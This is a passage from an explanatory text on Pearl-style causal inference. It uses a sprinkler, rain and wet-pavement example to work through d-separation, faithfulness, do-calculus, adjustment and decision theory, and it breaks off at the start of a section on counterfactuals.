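When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is wet with probability 0.914, and when it is off, with probability 0.458. Both figures depend on how likely rain is in each case. Rain falls on 0.07 / 0.45 = 0.156 of the days with the sprinkler on and on 0.28 / 0.55 = 0.509 of the days with it off. The table for the pavement supplies the rest:

P(wet|sprinkler on) = 0.156 × 0.99 + 0.844 × 0.9 = 0.914

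P(wet|sprinkler off) = 0.509 × 0.9 = 0.458

Seeing the sprinkler on changes the forecast for the pavement in two ways. A running sprinkler wets the pavement directly, which is the arrow from sprinkler to pavement. It is also evidence about the season, which affects the pavement through rain. Inferring the season from its effect on the sprinkler is abduction, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the dry season from 0.5 to 0.889. Rain is rare in the dry season, so its probability drops to 0.889 × 0.1 + 0.111 × 0.6 = 0.156. If the sprinkler is off, the season is probably rainy, and the probability of rain rises to 0.509.

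A householder who considered only the direct path from the sprinkler to the pavement would leave the probability of rain at 0.35 whether the sprinkler was on or off. With the sprinkler on, she would predict a wet pavement with probability 0.932, which is nearly right because a running sprinkler usually wets the pavement by itself. With it off, she would predict 0.315, but her diary would show a wet pavement on 45.8% of such days. The better forecast relies partly on a path that is not causal, since turning the sprinkler off does not bring rain. She can still use that forecast to decide whether to wear boots, but not to decide whether to switch the sprinkler on or off.

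### Which observations carry information

Whether one variable helps to predict another depends on the paths between them, and a path can run along the arrows or against them. Any three neighbouring variables on a path form a chain, a fork or a collider. The pavement graph contains all three. The collider row below fixes the season as rainy so that the path through the season doesn't affect the comparison.

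| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | sprinkler → wet → slippery | P(slippery) is 0.731 with the sprinkler on, 0.367 with it off | 0.8 either way, if the pavement is wet |
| Fork | sprinkler ← season → rain | P(rain) is 0.156 with the sprinkler on, 0.509 with it off | 0.1 either way, in the dry season |
| Collider | sprinkler → wet ← rain | P(rain) is 0.6 either way | 0.623 with the sprinkler on, 1 with it off, if the pavement is wet |

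Knowing the middle variable closes a chain or a fork and opens a collider. The opening of the collider is what produces explaining away.

The definition of d-separation extends this to longer paths. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z.

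For instance, two paths connect the sprinkler to the rain. One is a fork at the season, and conditioning on the season blocks it. The other has a collider at the wet pavement, which blocks it as long as nobody knows the state of the pavement. So the sprinkler and the rain are independent given the season.

The independences found in this way hold whatever numbers are in the tables. Pearl reports that the criterion finds every independence that the factorisation implies, in time proportional to the number of arrows. We can therefore use it to test a graph against a diary. Each pair of variables without an arrow between them must be independent given some set of the others, and the pavement graph has five such pairs. If wet pavements turned out to be slippery more often in one season than in the other, the graph would be missing an arrow, perhaps one for the effect of frost.

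### Combining predictive and diagnostic evidence

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, kept two kinds of support separate at every variable so that a program could reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes without circularity. A wet pavement makes slipperiness more probable, and slipperiness makes a wet pavement more probable, so without this separation the two variables could keep raising each other's probabilities with no new evidence. Predictive support is the probability of each value given the evidence that arrives through the variable's causes. Diagnostic support is the probability of the evidence that arrives through its effects, given each value. Multiplying the two and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the current probability of each value. This is Bayes' rule with predictive support in place of the prior.

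Suppose that it is the dry season, the householder sees the sprinkler on, and a visitor reports that the pavement is not slippery. At the variable for the wet pavement, the calculation is:

| | Wet | Not wet |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive support, from the season and the sprinkler | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Diagnostic support, from the visitor's report | 0.2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Rescaled | 0.666 | 0.334 |

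Each variable then passes messages to its neighbours, and each message leaves out whatever its recipient contributed. The variable for slipperiness therefore receives 0.909 rather than 0.666, because 0.666 already includes the visitor's report. Applying the report again to 0.666 would count it twice and lower the probability of a wet pavement to 0.285.

The message to rain consists of two probabilities for the visitor's report: 0.208 if it rained and 0.28 if it did not. These lower the probability of rain from the dry season's 0.1 to 0.076. Without the report, both numbers would be 1, and the probability of rain would stay at 0.1 even though the sprinkler is on. The messages thus reproduce the rule for colliders. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* introduced this treatment of several causes in 1983, with the example of a Mr Holmes,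 whose neighbour phones to tell him that his burglar alarm is sounding. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, so he thinks a burglary less likely. If the neighbour had not called, the news of the earthquake would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was.

In a polytree the messages settle after a single pass. The pavement graph has a loop, and if the season, the sprinkler and the rain are all unknown, messages can circulate around it indefinitely. One of Pearl's remedies is to run the calculation once assuming each season, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of that season given the evidence. With only the visitor's report as evidence, the probability of a wet pavement is 0.369 in the dry season and 0.217 in the rainy one. The weights are 0.430 and 0.570, so the overall probability is 0.283.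 In a graph with many loops, the number of runs can grow exponentially.

### What observations show about the direction of arrows

None of these calculations required the arrows to be causal. The arrow between fire and smoke could point either way, and larger networks can also be drawn with different arrows. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses made-up data on rain, a sprinkler, and a wet and slippery sidewalk. The standard way to build a network is to put the variables in some order, then draw arrows to each one from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. Starting with rain and the sprinkler yields the familiar graph. Starting with the wet sidewalk yields arrows from "wet" to everything else, and another from the sprinkler to rain. Both networks give rain a probability of 1/4 and give the same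 answer to every other question of association, but they make different predictions about what would happen if someone covered the sidewalk with a tarpaulin.

A reply to the post points out that the causal network needs eight numbers and the backward one nine, which is a reason to prefer the causal network even before anyone intervenes on the sidewalk. Another commenter objects that the same figures could describe camping, swimming, eating s'mores and being tired, in which case the backward network would be right. The thread's answer is that rain and the sprinkler are independent in this data, but tiredness and swimming would not be in real data. That answer correctly treats the independence as the evidence, since the causal network is smaller because it leaves out an arrow between two independent variables. Without such an independence, counting numbers doesn't help, because fire → smoke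 and smoke → fire need three each.

In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) worked out exactly how much we can learn from the independences. Two graphs are observationally equivalent if they can represent the same joint distributions. Verma and Pearl proved that this holds if and only if the graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is unshielded if no arrow joins its two causes. Among three variables in a row, the chain in either direction and the fork are equivalent, since each makes the outer variables independent given the middle one. The collider is not equivalent to them, because it makes the outer variables independent only until we learn the middle one.

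The pavement graph has one unshielded collider, where the sprinkler and rain meet at the wet pavement. A search through a long diary could find it. The sprinkler and rain become independent once we hold the season fixed, and dependent again if we also hold the pavement fixed, so the pavement must be their common effect. That settles two arrows. It also settles the arrow from wet to slippery, because reversing it would create new colliders at the pavement. The links to the season stay partly open:

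- sprinkler ← season → rain
- sprinkler → season → rain
- sprinkler ← season ← rain

The five links can be pointed in 32 ways, and only these three fit the diary. We have to know something about seasons to reject the idea that sprinklers bring on the dry season.

If the diary omits the season, the search cannot determine the direction of any causal link. The sprinkler and rain are then associated, and no recorded variable explains the association, so the search has to link them directly, which shields the collider. A graph in which slipperiness wets the pavement, and the wet pavement causes both rain and the sprinkler, would fit such a diary perfectly. The record in the forum post also lacks the season, but in that record the sprinkler and rain are independent.

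### Faithfulness

Pearl and Russell describe two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either lands heads. Each coin is associated with the bell, but the coins are independent of each other. A collider, in which both coins affect the bell, produces this pattern. A model in which the bell affects both coins could also produce it, but only if the probabilities were tuned so that the association between the coins cancels out.

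The pavement in the dry season shows the cancellation. A backward network has arrows from the pavement to the sprinkler and rain, and from the sprinkler to rain. It must set the probability of rain at 0.109 when the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, 1 when the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is off, and 0.011 when the pavement is not wet. With these values, the probability of rain averages exactly 0.1 whether the sprinkler is on or off. If we raise the first value from 0.109 to 0.15, the probability of rain becomes 0.137 with the sprinkler on but stays at 0.1 with it off, so rain and the sprinkler are no longer independent. In the causal network, they remain independent whatever values we put in the tables.

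Inferring direction from independence therefore requires assuming that the only independences in the distribution are those that d-separation implies. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, though Pearl calls it stability. The usual defence is that drawing the numbers in the tables at random from a continuous range would produce an exact cancellation with probability zero.

Real diaries are finite, however, so a weak dependence can look like no dependence. A commenter on the forum post notes that distinguishing a chain from a collider requires distinguishing the product of two effects from zero. If each of a chain's two links has a correlation of 0.1, its ends have a correlation of 0.01. Distinguishing 0.1 from zero at the usual standard of two standard errors takes about 400 observations, but distinguishing 0.01 takes about 40,000. The experiments in *Causal Discovery with False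 Positive Error Control* (2026) confirm that samples often appear to violate faithfulness even though exact violations have measure zero. Standard search algorithms made errors on such data, while a more cautious algorithm that relies on a weaker assumption made almost no false discoveries. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) found that neural networks' accuracy at recovering graphs, and how fast it improves with more data, also depend on how far the true dependences are from zero.

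Some ordinary mechanisms violate faithfulness exactly. One example is a staircase light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. If each switch is up half the time, knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. A search for associations between pairs of variables therefore finds none. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) studies a noisy version of this arrangement and shows that weaker assumptions can reveal that a relationship exists, but not its direction. Under one such set of assumptions, any of the three variables could be the common effect.

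The staircase example depends on the switches being up exactly half the time, so the measure-zero defence still has some force there. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) raises control systems as a class of counterexamples against which the defence has no force. A thermostat, for example, stops the weather from affecting a room's temperature. Kennaway simulated a simple controller for 1,000 seconds. The controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.002 with the controller's output and 0.043 with the outside disturbance, although both were direct causes of it. In a simulation of that length, correlations below about 0.05 in magnitude are indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although there was no direct link between them. Changing the settings or collecting more data does not restore the missing correlations, because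 the controller's function is to hold the quantity steady.

These systems contain feedback, so they fall outside the acyclic graphs of Verma and Pearl's theorem, but someone looking for causes in a table of measurements may not know that a controller is operating. If the owner's sprinkler had a soil sensor and kept the lawn equally damp in all weather, it would seem from a diary that neither rain nor the sprinkler affected the soil's dampness. The risk of such a mistake is small with the simple pavement model, because the effects are large and nothing regulates the wetness.

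### When a mechanism changes

A prediction learned from a diary can also fail even if the diary is accurate. Suppose the owner fits a timer that runs the sprinkler on 45% of days in each season. The sprinkler runs and rain falls as often as before, and rain still depends on the season in the same way. But the sprinkler no longer depends on the season, so whether it is running is no longer evidence about rain.

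| | Owner follows the season | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain\|sprinkler on) | 0.156 | 0.35 |
| P(wet\|sprinkler on) | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| P(wet\|sprinkler off) | 0.458 | 0.315 |
| P(wet\|sprinkler on, dry season) | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The householder who ignored the season is now right. The one who learned from the diary is wrong, by an amount that depends on how much of each forecast came from the path through the season. The forecast for days with the sprinkler on barely changes. Almost a third of the forecast for days with it off came from that path, so that forecast is now far too high. A forecast that takes the season into account remains accurate, because knowing the season had already blocked the path.

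Pearl suggested in 1986 that people remember how causes produce effects, not how effects indicate causes, because the first kind of relationship is more stable. Predictions can be unstable too. P(rain|sprinkler on) depends on both the owner's habits and the weather, so it changes when either does. Someone with the causal graph has to change only the sprinkler's table, as when the owner halved the use of the sprinkler, but this time the change also removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler. Pearl gives a similar example of a lawn under a tent, where one deletes only the arrow from rain to wet grass.

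Such a change can also give evidence about causal direction that the old diary lacked. Pearl describes a method he developed with Tian in 2001 that looks for spontaneous local changes and traces their consequences. Suppose we know that the timer altered only what sets the sprinkler. If the sprinkler caused the season, the probability of the dry season on a day with the sprinkler running would still be 0.889. It has fallen to 0.5, which rules out the graph sprinkler → season → rain. The graph in which rain causes the season remains possible until something changes the rain.

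## Predicting the effect of an action

Someone who switches the sprinkler on by hand changes a mechanism, as the timer did. Pearl represents the action by replacing one equation in the structural model, as with the weight on the spring. The sprinkler's equation becomes:

sprinkler = on

The expression do(sprinkler on) means replacing the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = on" and leaving the equations for the season, the rain, the pavement and its slipperiness unchanged. P(wet|do(sprinkler on)) is the probability of a wet pavement in the altered model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to econometrics, where Haavelmo modified equations in this way in 1943 and Strotz and Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl credits a lecture that Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991, with a slide showing that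 when someone manipulates a variable, the arrows into it disappear from the graph and the others remain.

The altered model still has independent background variables, so its joint distribution is again a product with one factor for each variable. Four of the factors are the old ones. The sprinkler's factor is now 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so it drops out:

P(season, rain, wet, slippery|do(sprinkler on)) = P(season) × P(rain|season) × P(wet|sprinkler on, rain) × P(slippery|wet)

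The truncated factorisation gives the probability of a complete state after do(x). If the state agrees with x, its probability is the product of the factors for all the variables the action doesn't set. Otherwise, its probability is zero. An action that sets several variables removes the factor for each of them.

Summing over the season gives rain its usual probability of 0.35, and the table for the pavement supplies the rest:

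P(wet|do(sprinkler on)) = 0.35 × 0.99 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.9315

P(wet|do(sprinkler off)) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

| Probability of a wet pavement | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler seen | 0.914 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Sprinkler set | 0.9315 | 0.315 | 0.617 |

The association understates the effect because days with the sprinkler off fall mostly in the rainy season, when rain often wets the pavement instead. Those days account for 0.143 of the 0.161 gap between the two differences. The other 0.018 comes from days with the sprinkler on, when rain is less common.

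A confounder can also reverse the sign of an apparent effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that looks beneficial but is harmful on average. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, 95% of whom have it. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

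Among the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, a difference of 0.42. But 74% of the treated patients were resistant, compared with only 5% of the untreated. If everyone took the drug, only the 25% who are resistant would survive. If nobody did, the survival rate would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The average effect of the drug is therefore 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15.

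### Acting on a variable blocks abduction from it

Seeing the sprinkler on raises the probability of the dry season from 0.5 to 0.889 and lowers the probability of rain from 0.35 to 0.156. Switching it on changes neither probability. Pearl writes in his 2014 survey that removing the sprinkler's equation "ensures the suppression of any abductive inferences" from the variable acted on.

The contrast is sharper for the pavement, which has two causes to diagnose. Suppose that somebody hoses it until it is wet:

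| Probability | Pavement seen wet | Pavement hosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.620 | 0.45 |
| Rain | 0.484 | 0.35 |
| Pavement slippery | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Hosing changes what we should expect downstream, but the probabilities of the usual causes go back to their priors.

After an intervention, abduction from the other variables still works. P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of y when someone has set x and then observed z, and it equals P(y, z|do(x)) / P(z|do(x)). An owner who switches the sprinkler on and then finds the pavement wet should put the probability of rain at 0.3465 / 0.9315 = 0.372. This is slightly above the 0.35 from before the owner saw the pavement, because the sprinkler sometimes misses. For a neighbour who merely saw the sprinkler on and the pavement wet, the probability is 0.168, because the neighbour can also infer something about the season from the sprinkler being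 on.

### Getting an effect from a diary

Every factor in the truncated factorisation is an ordinary conditional probability. If the diary covers all the variables and the graph is right, we can therefore compute the effect of switching the sprinkler on from days when nobody interfered with it. One way is to divide the original joint probability by the factor that the action removes. For states with the sprinkler on:

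P(state|do(sprinkler on)) = P(state) / P(sprinkler on|season)

To predict the effect of turning the sprinkler on, we divide each joint probability by the probability that the sprinkler is on in that season, which is 0.8 in the dry season and 0.1 in the rainy one. Conditioning on the sprinkler being on divides by the overall probability that it is on, 0.45, for both seasons.

In a diary of 1,000 typical days, the sprinkler is on for 400 dry-season days and 50 rainy-season days. Counting each of the 400 days 1.25 times and each of the 50 days ten times gives 500 for each season, matching the actual split between seasons. The pavement is wet on 93.15% of these reweighted days. Gutmann (2025) calls this method inverse probability weighting in *Actions and their Effects* and warns that its usefulness depends on the effective sample size. In this example, the 50 rainy-season days make up half of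 the total weight.

The same calculation takes a more familiar form if we work out the probability of a wet pavement in each season and then average:

P(wet|do(sprinkler on)) = P(wet|on, dry) × P(dry) + P(wet|on, rainy) × P(rainy) = 0.909 × 0.5 + 0.954 × 0.5 = 0.9315

This adjusts for the season. The observed 0.914 is an average of the same two numbers, but its weights are 0.889 and 0.111, the proportions of the seasons among days when the sprinkler is on.

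Gutmann applies adjustment to records of 700 kidney-stone operations collected in 1986. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, but open surgery did better on both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It arose because surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Weighting the success rates for small and large stones by their shares of all patients (51% and 49%) gives 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the alternative. These adjusted figures are the effects of the treatments only if stone size is the sole confounder, which cannot be determined from these records.

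If the diary records rain but not the season, we can adjust for rain instead and get the same answer, 0.99 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.9315. A set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it meets Pearl's back-door criterion. It must block every path between the cause and the effect that begins with an arrow into the cause, and it must contain nothing that the cause affects. The only such path here is sprinkler ← season → rain → wet, and either the season or rain blocks it. In the drug example, adjusting for hypertension is enough for the same reason. We don't need to measure resistance, because it influences the prescription only through hypertension.

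The second condition rules out adjusting for everything in the diary, because slipperiness is a consequence of the sprinkler. If we adjust for slipperiness alone, the adjusted probability of a wet pavement is 0.850 with the sprinkler on and 0.599 with it off, and the apparent effect shrinks from 0.617 to 0.251.

### The rules of do-calculus

In 1995 Pearl published three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain do(x). The aim is to remove every do, so that the result can be estimated from observational data. Each rule applies if a certain d-separation holds in the graph after specific arrows are deleted. In the table, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

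| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add or drop an observation | P(y\|do(x), z, w) = P(y\|do(x), w) | Those into X |
| 2. Exchange an action and an observation | P(y\|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y\|do(x), z, w) | Those into X and those out of Z |
| 3. Add or drop an action | P(y\|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y\|do(x), w) | Those into X, and those into any member of Z that is not an ancestor of W once the arrows into X have gone |

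Each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph that remains. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths by which Z could be associated with Y without affecting it. If all of these are closed, seeing z and doing z give the same probabilities for Y. In rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves the paths by which Z could affect Y. If these are closed, doing z does not change the probabilities for Y.

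Rule 3 would fail without its exception. If the sprinkler hums when it runs, the probability of rain is 0.156 for someone who hears the hum, but 0.35 if he switched the sprinkler on himself. The action changes the probability even though the sprinkler does not affect rain. Because the sprinkler is an ancestor of the hum, the exception keeps the arrow from season to sprinkler, and the path from sprinkler to rain stays open. Rule 3 therefore correctly forbids dropping the action.

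In the 2014 survey, Pearl uses the rules to derive the adjustment for rain when the season is unrecorded:

1. By ordinary probability, P(wet|do(on)) is the sum, over rain and no rain, of P(wet|do(on), rain) × P(rain|do(on)).
2. Rule 3 turns P(rain|do(on)) into P(rain). With the arrow into the sprinkler deleted, the only path from sprinkler to rain runs through the wet pavement, a collider that nobody has observed.
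3. Rule 2 turns P(wet|do(on), rain) into P(wet|on, rain). With the arrow out of the sprinkler deleted, the only path from sprinkler to pavement runs through rain, which is known.

The result is the sum of P(wet|on, rain) × P(rain), which contains no do.

Pearl suspected that the rules were complete, meaning that whenever the graph and the observational distribution determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will derive it. Two independent proofs appeared in 2006, one of them by Shpitser and Pearl. The other, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012), shows that the rules can reproduce each step of an algorithm already known to succeed on every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta also show that rule 1 is redundant. Deleting more arrows can only separate more variables, so wherever rule 1 applies, rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and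 rule 3 can then remove it.

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm that the do-calculus is complete for the classical problem but show that it is incomplete when the data may be any collection of partial distributions, such as several that each cover only two of the variables. In their counterexample, which has four observed variables and one hidden one, three of the pairwise distributions determine a fourth, but no sequence of the rules derives it. Their definition of completeness lets each step rewrite only terms already in the expression, so the result leaves open whether a more permissive calculus would succeed.

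These calculations assume that the graph is known. A diary alone is consistent with three graphs for the pavement, and the sprinkler's effect is not the same in all of them. In two, the season affects the sprinkler, and P(wet|do(on)) is the 0.9315 computed above, whether the season causes the rain or the rain causes the season. In the third, the sprinkler causes the season, so there is no back-door path and P(wet|do(on)) is the observed 0.914. In all three, wetting the pavement makes it slippery with probability 0.8. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock, 2018) describes weaker versions of the calculus, by Zhang and by Hyttinen and colleagues, that rely only on the causal structure one can reliably infer from the data. Such a calculus could produce the 0.8 but not the 0.9315, which depends on which graph is correct.

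### Hidden confounders and randomisation

Some effects are not identifiable from observational data even when the causal graph is known. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and a hidden variable U affects both. U is true half the time, and X always copies it. In both models, Y occurs in a quarter of the cases with X and four-fifths of those without, so observational data can't distinguish the models. They differ when X is true and U is false, which never happens without intervention. In that case, Y always occurs in the first model but occurs only a quarter of the time in the second. Forcing X to be true creates this combination in half of all cases, so the probability of Y becomes 5/8 in the first model and 1/4 in the second.

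An action's effect can sometimes be identified despite a hidden common cause. The unrecorded season is one such cause, and adjusting for rain removed the confounding it created. Tian and Pearl proved in 2002 that the effect of X on all the other variables together is identifiable exactly when no chain of hidden common causes connects X to one of its direct effects. A hidden common cause of the sprinkler and the wet pavement would therefore prevent identification. For example, if the owner ran the sprinkler on the days when he also washed the car, and the diary did not mention the car, no adjustment could separate the two sources of water.

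Randomisation solves this problem by changing how the data arise. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning and runs the sprinkler on heads. The coin toss replaces the sprinkler's old equation and is unrelated to the season, the car or anything else that wets the pavement, so no back-door path remains, even through causes nobody has thought of. The proportion of wet days after heads then estimates P(wet|do(on)). The timer also happened to run the sprinkler independently of these causes, which is why the diary kept under it showed 0.932 and 0.315. In the drug example, survival rates in a randomised trial would be 25% with the drug and 40% without it.

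The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a trial of a hypertension drug in the same terms. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes such a drug, but in the trial a coin toss determines who takes it. Do-calculus matters most when an experiment is not an option. Eberhardt and Scheines note in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that assigning values at random can be impossible or unethical, and that even when feasible, it is not always the best way to learn a causal structure.

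### Choosing an action

A garden owner is holding an outdoor party and does not know the season. Rain would cost him £100. Running the sprinkler costs £5 in water and does not benefit the guests. His diary shows that it rained on 15.6% of the days when the sprinkler was on and 50.9% of the days when it was off. If he chooses by these figures, he will run the sprinkler as if that would prevent rain.

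Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, appears to recommend just that. It ranks each act x by its conditional expected utility, the sum over possible states y of:

P(y|x) × V(x, y)

The expected value of an act x is the average of V(x, y), the value of doing x when the state is y, weighted by the probability of each state. In causal decision theory, these probabilities depend on what the act would bring about, so with a causal graph we can write them as P(y|do(x)) instead of P(y|x).

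| Expected loss | Run the sprinkler | Leave it off |
|---|---|---|
| Using P(rain\|sprinkler) | £20.56 | £50.91 |
| Using P(rain\|do(sprinkler)) | £40 | £35 |

In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, running the sprinkler is auspicious but not efficacious, because it would be evidence of good weather but would not improve the weather.

Philosophers usually argue about this using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to them in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected value under the evidential formula is $900,000 for taking only the opaque box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal theorists reply that the money is already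 in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

Defenders of the evidential theory can often avoid the bad advice without giving up their formula. The owner's sprinkler habits reflect the season, but if he knows that it is the dry season, the probability of rain is 0.1 whether he runs the sprinkler or not, so by the formula he should save the £5. Ellery Eells and Huw Price made a similar argument in the 1980s about an agent's own motives. An owner who has lost track of the season may still notice that he feels like watering. If the season influences the switch only through that inclination, noticing it screens off the correlation between switch and rain, because the inclination is already evidence of dry weather and acting on it adds no further evidence.

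This reply, known as the tickle defence, works well for the sprinkler but is less secure in general. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes a predictor who considers both the subject's inclination and whether the subject will follow through. The act is then evidence about the prediction even for someone who knows the inclination perfectly. Arif Ahmed objected in a 2010 paper that sophisticated versions of the defence make an agent's choice unstable in cases where the right act is obvious. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends a modest version, in which some processes of deliberation break the correlation between act and state.

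In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that the two camps use the same formula but disagree about what to put into it. One can condition on the sprinkler being on, or on an action that turns it on. The action is an extra variable with an arrow into the sprinkler and no causes in the model. By d-separation, it is independent of everything it does not affect, including rain. Conditioning on it therefore leaves the probability of rain at 0.35, and under Jeffrey's formula it is better to leave the sprinkler off. On this account, people who take both boxes regard their choice as an intervention, while people who take one box regard it as an ordinary event with causes that the predictor can detect.

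The proposal clarifies the dispute without settling it. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* points out that an agent may have no intervention available in the technical sense. A robot whose program fully determines its choice still has to choose, and so does a person whose choice has sufficient causes. If the only independent influence on the act were random electrical noise in the agent's muscles, that noise would count as an intervention, but it would be absurd to evaluate the act by conditioning on something the agent doesn't control. Stern reports a possible reply, that the standards of rational choice apply only to choices that are independent of their surroundings. People facing Newcomb's predictor would then have to reason as though they were making such a choice while believing they probably weren't.

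An intervention can also be evidence about things it does not affect. Stern gives the example of a pregnant woman who has learned from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies tend to do better if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. Taking up smoking would make the genetic condition less probable, by explaining away the low weight, but would not prevent it. The owner would be in the same position if an oracle told him that the pavement will be wet this evening. The probability of rain would then be 0.372 if he switches the sprinkler on and 1 if he switches it off. If he decided by conditioning on interventions, he would run the sprinkler to avoid rain, even though the sprinkler does not affect the rain.

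Uncertainty about the chances causes similar trouble. In Schwarz's example, an agent divides her belief equally between two hypotheses. Under the first, an intervention and a certain outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and under the second, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent under each hypothesis, but intervening still raises her probability for the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and so her probability for the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82. Stern's earlier remedy was to calculate expected utility separately under each causal hypothesis and weight the results by the agent's beliefs before the act. Schwarz accepts this remedy but argues that it makes interventions unnecessary, since the hypotheses can already specify what is in the box. This takes us back to the causal decision theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Stern later suggested that a genuine choice has the same chance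 of going any way, whatever else is true. The choice would then be no evidence about which hypothesis is true, but few people's choices seem to meet such a strict standard.

The owner of the sprinkler gets the same sensible advice from the causal theory, the tickle defence and Glymour and Meek's proposal. Their advice differs only when someone has predicted the act, has foreseen its effects, or is unsure how the chances of the act relate to the chances of the outcome. In such cases, P(y|do(x)) still describes the act's effect under a given model, but the agent also needs a principle for weighing models and evidence against one another, which do-calculus does not provide.

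### When actions are not surgical

Replacing one equation is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention on A as a "surgical" change that can alter B only through A. The philosopher James Woodward made this notion central to his account of causation in 2003. An intervention need not involve a human agent, so a power cut that stops the sprinkler may qualify, and many deliberate acts do not.

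An act can fail to be an intervention because it depends on something else in the model. In the encyclopedia's example, an experimenter freely sets the dial of a barometer, but checks the atmospheric pressure first and sets the dial to match, so the dial still predicts storms. Likewise, if an owner looks at the sky before deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler, the sprinkler remains evidence about the weather, however freely he decides.

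An act can also have a side effect. Giving patients a useless drug, for example, may lead them to recover because they expect to. In the sprinkler example, suppose that connecting the hose spills enough water to wet the pavement half the time. The pavement will then be wet with probability 0.966 after the owner acts, compared with 0.9315 for an intervention without the spill. A scientist who wants to know what sprinklers do should use the lower figure, but an owner who wants to know what will happen if he connects the hose should use the higher one. Both figures can be computed if someone has noticed the spill. Pearl's method allows an action to change several equations, but it doesn't determine which ones a real action changes.

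Many policies shift a variable without fixing it. Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish such "soft" interventions from "hard" ones. A soft intervention replaces a factor in the factorisation, whereas a hard one removes it. If a water charge leads the owner to halve his use of the sprinkler in each season, the new factor is 0.4 in the dry season and 0.05 in the rainy one, and the probability of a wet pavement falls from 0.663 to 0.489. The arrow from the season to the sprinkler remains, so abduction is still possible. The probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on is still 0.156, because the proportion of sprinkler days that fall in each season has not changed.

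Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has raised a more basic objection. Replacing one equation and keeping the rest assumes that mechanisms are separable, and she argues that in many systems they are not. In a car's carburettor, for instance, the shape of a single chamber governs several causal relations, so an engineer who alters one alters the others. Similarly, the pavement's slope determines how well it sheds water from the sprinkler and from rain, so nobody could relay the paving to change one without changing the other.

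The objection limits which equations a person could alter alone, but the calculation for the sprinkler still holds because its switch is separate from the weather and the paving. Whether a variable has such a switch depends on the system, and someone has to check this before trusting P(y|do(x)) as a forecast. The check is usually easy for a drug or a sprinkler. But a government can change a country's inflation rate only through taxes, interest rates or price controls, each of which has other effects. Setting inflation to 2% may therefore have no single effect unless the method is specified.

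## Working out what would have happened

On a morning when the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, the owner may ask whether the pavement would have been wet with the sprinkler off. P(wet|sprinkler off) does not answer his question, because it describes days when the sprinkler was off. P(wet|do(sprinkler off)) does not answer it either, because it averages over all days without using what he can see this morning. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023) point out in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* that he cannot add his observations to the second expression. In a model where someone has switched the sprinkler off, the observation that it is on has probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero.

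Pearl's procedure avoids this by using the observations first and changing the model afterwards:

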